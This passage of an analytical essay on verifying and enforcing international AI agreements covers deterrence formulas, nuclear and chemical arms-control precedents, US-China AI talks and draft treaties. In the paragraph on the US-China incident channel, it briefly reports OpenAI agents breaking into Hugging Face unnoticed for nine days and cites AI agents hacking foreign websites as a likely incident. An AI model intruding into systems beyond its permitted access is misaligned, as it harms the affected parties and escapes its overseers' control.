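The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has asked for additional rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would be clearer than a general demand for human control but only a little easier to verify. Outsiders can see that a weapon hit a person, but they often can't tell whether a machine chose that person as the target.

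### Whether a more capable AI would help

If inspectors had the records, AI could help them by reading thousands of them, comparing the operator's video with the weapon's own data and looking for signs of forgery. The AI's ability matters for detecting forgery, since a state with the best video-generating software might fool a weaker detector. Inspectors could rely less on the detector if they also had satellite images or independent radio recordings of the attack.

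AI might also make states more willing to open their records if they could give the log of an attack to an inspecting program that both sides erase afterwards. Harack and colleagues describe such privacy-preserving checks as the ideal, but expect them to be extremely difficult, partly because somebody would have to turn the law of war into tests that a computer can apply. Ordinary software would be enough for a narrower test, such as checking whether a registered console sent a command before the weapon fired.

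If a state does not consent to inspections, inspectors must rely on satellite images, intercepted signals, captured weapons and informers' reports. A more capable AI could search this evidence faster and might find a large test programme in the desert. But it could not detect a deleted instruction in a drone that nobody has captured, and even the most capable AI could not examine the record of a disputed attack if the state refused to release it.

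## What states will accept and what follows a breach

If inspectors catch a government breaking an AI treaty, any penalty has to come from other governments, which may be unwilling to impose one because they need the offender's trade or fear its army. A treaty can therefore go unenforced even if inspectors reliably detect violations.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that a treaty limits training runs and a government is considering a secret one. Let $p$ be the chance that other states detect it, $C$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the gain from the run. If the government keeps the gain even when caught, it does better to comply when

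$$pC > G$$

Suppose the run would bring a commercial advantage worth $20 billion, and being caught would cost $100 billion in lost trade. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected cost is $50 billion, so cheating does not pay. The inspectors could be much less reliable, since any chance of detection above 20% would make the expected cost exceed the gain.

Now suppose the government believes the run would give it a lasting lead over every rival, and values that lead at 5 trillion dollars. The expected cost is still 50 billion dollars, or 1% of the gain. A perfect monitor would raise the cost to only 2% of the gain.

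Early detection helps because a government that has to stop halfway faces the penalty and also loses the gain. It then compares the expected penalty, $pC$, with the expected gain, $(1-p)G$, and complies if $p$ is greater than $G/(G+C)$. This threshold is 17% in the commercial example but 98% for the lasting lead.

False accusations weaken deterrence. If an honest government faces the penalty with probability $f$, honesty reduces its risk by only $p-f$, so deterrence requires $(p-f)C > G$. In the commercial example, a 35% chance of a false accusation would make cheating worthwhile even though inspectors catch half of all cheats.

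Some leaders talk as if the lead in AI were decisive. President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times story by Frudd (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, that a state that expects a permanent advantage has no reason to join a scheme that warns its rival. He thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure a temporary lead would last. A decisive lead would also reduce $C$, because the winner might be strong enough to ignore any penalty.

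### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven.

Suppose that instruments record 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections give them a 20% chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven give them a 42% chance. (Real inspectors would probably do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.) If a state loses three times as much from being caught as it gains from the tests, deterring it takes at least a 33% chance of detection, so seven inspections are enough but three are not. If it loses ten times as much,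 three are enough.

Seismologists could estimate the chance of detection, but not what a secret test was worth to Moscow or how much doubt Washington could accept. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required on-site inspection.

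Opponents of a ban could also point to a real way to cheat, which was to muffle the tremor by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. They assumed such a cavity would be easy to dig and hide, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects similar disputes over AI. For example, an opponent of a limit on computing could call it unverifiable by assuming that a cheat's engineers would get far more work out of each chip than anyone has yet achieved.

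He suggests settling some of these questions before political positions harden, through tests with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent repetition. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring over two decades, and negotiators later built the group's ideas into the test-ban treaty of 1996. That treaty has still not entered into force, although its instruments work and detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

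### More assurance and more exposure

Inspections in 1963 would also have given each side a chance to spy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. They consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control and use Iraq after the Gulf War as one of their cases.

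The trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. A missile silo stays in one place and has one obvious use. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres somewhere between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

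AI can help inspectors detect secret training runs, but it also lets them infer more about matters outside their remit. Suppose a state reports its total chip use every week. An inspector can check each total against the limit without AI. An inspector who uses AI to combine the totals with satellite images, job advertisements and data on chip shipments might also work out when the state's next model will be ready, or how quickly the state could switch its chips to military work. The state must also consider what future AI systems might infer from the data it hands over today.

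Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state fear spying more. He concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder. This is a problem for the argument for AI monitors, because the highly capable monitor that premise 5 requires may be the one a rival refuses to admit.

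The best reply is confidential verification. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The colour-blind man with the red and green balls learned that their colours differed, but not which ball was red. In the same way, a state could in principle prove that the jobs in a signed log add up to less than the limit, without revealing the size of any job. If it did this every quarter, inspectors would receive four yes-or-no answers a year instead of 52 weekly totals, and even a very capable AI could infer little from those four answers.

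Daley accepts part of this reply. He wants inspectors to learn only whether the state is complying, and the state to be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown this for a whole treaty regime facing a hostile state. Even with a proof, a government would still have to judge how much remaining risk it should accept.

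Confidential methods work best for checking declared use. A proof about a log does not cover chips missing from that log, and inspectors who walk through a suspicious factory will see whatever is there, including any secrets. But rivals already watch each other's data centres by satellite, so a state weighing the loss of secrecy should count only what the treaty would reveal beyond that.

### What followed earlier breaches

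In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. When the agency asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

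North Korea froze its plutonium programme in 1994 under a deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test, fourteen years after inspectors had found the discrepancy. North Korea has since carried out five more tests, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

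The main disclosure about Iran came from an exiled opposition group, which revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002. IAEA inspectors then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and in 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran started to exceed the limits the following year. The American withdrawal raised $f$ in the formula, because the restored sanctions penalized Iran while it was complying.

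On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran then restricted the inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Military force also hurts people who have broken no rule. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, a missile destroyed an elementary school, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead.

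Syria shows that a credible threat can work. After a large chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. In September Syria agreed to join the chemical weapons treaty, and UN investigators confirmed that the attackers had used sarin. Syria then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria broke its promises. A joint UN team later blamed the government for further attacks, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and in November Russia vetoed the team's renewal. The United States carried out a limited strike alone in April 2017, and another with Britain and France a year later. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

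Inspectors, spies and exiles exposed these breaches with samples, satellite images and tip-offs. The evidence usually came years before an effective response, if one came at all, and these cases show that a government can survive being caught if a powerful ally protects it. They cannot show how often detection fails, because states hide breaches, as Syria did when it kept undeclared chemicals, and those that nobody finds go unrecorded.

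Delay would be more damaging with AI. North Korea took more than a decade to get from the first discrepancy to a bomb, while a secret training run may take months. Daley notes that inspectors who find a run only after somebody has copied the model can report what happened, but too late to serve as a warning. He wants the parties to agree on consequences in advance, from extra inspections up to suspension of market access.

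Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the terms, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy the procedure, but the United States and China would each have to accept that it might be used against them.

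### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have not agreed on anything so strict. After their leaders' summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify.

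The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA, the American government broadcaster, that one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold for passing those reports on. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But each government would report on itself, and it could not report what its companies had failed to notice. OpenAI, for example, did not notice for nine days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

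Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first phrase covers far more than the second, and an inspector would not know which to apply. The inspector would also have no text to consult, because no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

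Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them or of when the two countries would negotiate them. The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

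Some American analysts would welcome that. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. According to another article from the same publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over its inputs. This is a fair objection to a cap on AI in general, but it is weaker against a cap on large training runs, because the inputs the article lists include computing power and chip factories, which inspectors can count.

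### Other calls and draft treaties

A wider group of states has asked for more. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The statement calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

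The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies build most of the leading models. The Call is also not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it creates no agency and does not specify which capability levels would trigger a meeting.

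Companies have made their own voluntary promises, such as the White House accord. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms by signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. The French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a treaty would take years while companies carried on as before. He told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing law, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, similarly warn that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules. Existing law can reach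 companies in the countries that enforce it, but it cannot stop a government from running its own secret project.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. It requires its parties to offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated, and to report on what they have done. It sets no penalty for states that fail to do so, and it excludes national defence.

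The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes the harshest responses to a breach. Member states could answer a dangerous violation with trade restrictions and sanctions, and in severe cases with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware, even in states that had not signed. These threats might deter a small country. A threat to strike a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could start a war worse than the breach.

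### States outside and regulators under orders

A treaty can also use trade to put pressure on countries that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. Every country eventually joined, though affordable substitutes and money for poorer countries helped too. An AI treaty could similarly bar members from selling advanced chips to non-members, and few countries can make such chips themselves.

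China may be the hardest case for this method. The United States already refuses to sell China the most advanced chips, and on 16 November it tightened the rules on renting them abroad, so it has less left to withhold. KJZZ reports that Trump acknowledged the drawback of selling China no chips at all, saying "they'll make them themselves". Washington could still offer better chips as a reward for accepting inspections, but that would strengthen the rival it wants to limit.

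Signing does not guarantee compliance either, because a state may control its own regulator. Until 2012 Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission concluded that the Fukushima disaster resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. An AI regulator that answers to a minister who wants to win the AI race would be in a similar position. A more capable monitor would help it find more breaches, but the minister could still order it not to report them.

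The Council of Europe's convention requires its parties to have oversight bodies that act independently and impartially. Outsiders cannot easily check whether these bodies do so, so a treaty between rivals should not rely on national regulators alone. Daley proposes a jointly governed technical body that compares companies' records with other evidence and can ask for access itself. The body would still need protection from its members, since a single veto ended the UN team in Syria.

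### What a more capable monitor would add

A cheat pays a penalty only if inspectors get access to the evidence, recognise the breach, and persuade other governments to act. Suppose that they get access in half of all cases, recognise 60% of the breaches they have access to, and that governments act on 30% of their findings. The chance that a cheat pays is then

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.09.$$

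The cheat in the commercial example would comply only if this chance were above 20%. A perfect monitor would raise it from 9% to 15%, which is still too low. If governments acted on 90% of findings instead, the original monitor would be enough, because the chance would rise to 27%.

These percentages are invented, and the three steps affect one another. A monitor that makes fewer false accusations may persuade more governments to act, although Russia kept protecting Syria despite good evidence. If rival states suspect the monitor of spying, they may give it less access. If it recognised twice the share of breaches but had half the access, the overall result would be the same.

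A more capable monitor would probably help most by detecting a secret run sooner, so that other states could stop it before anyone copied the model. But it would save weeks at most, and governments that had not already agreed on a penalty could easily spend longer than that arguing about one.
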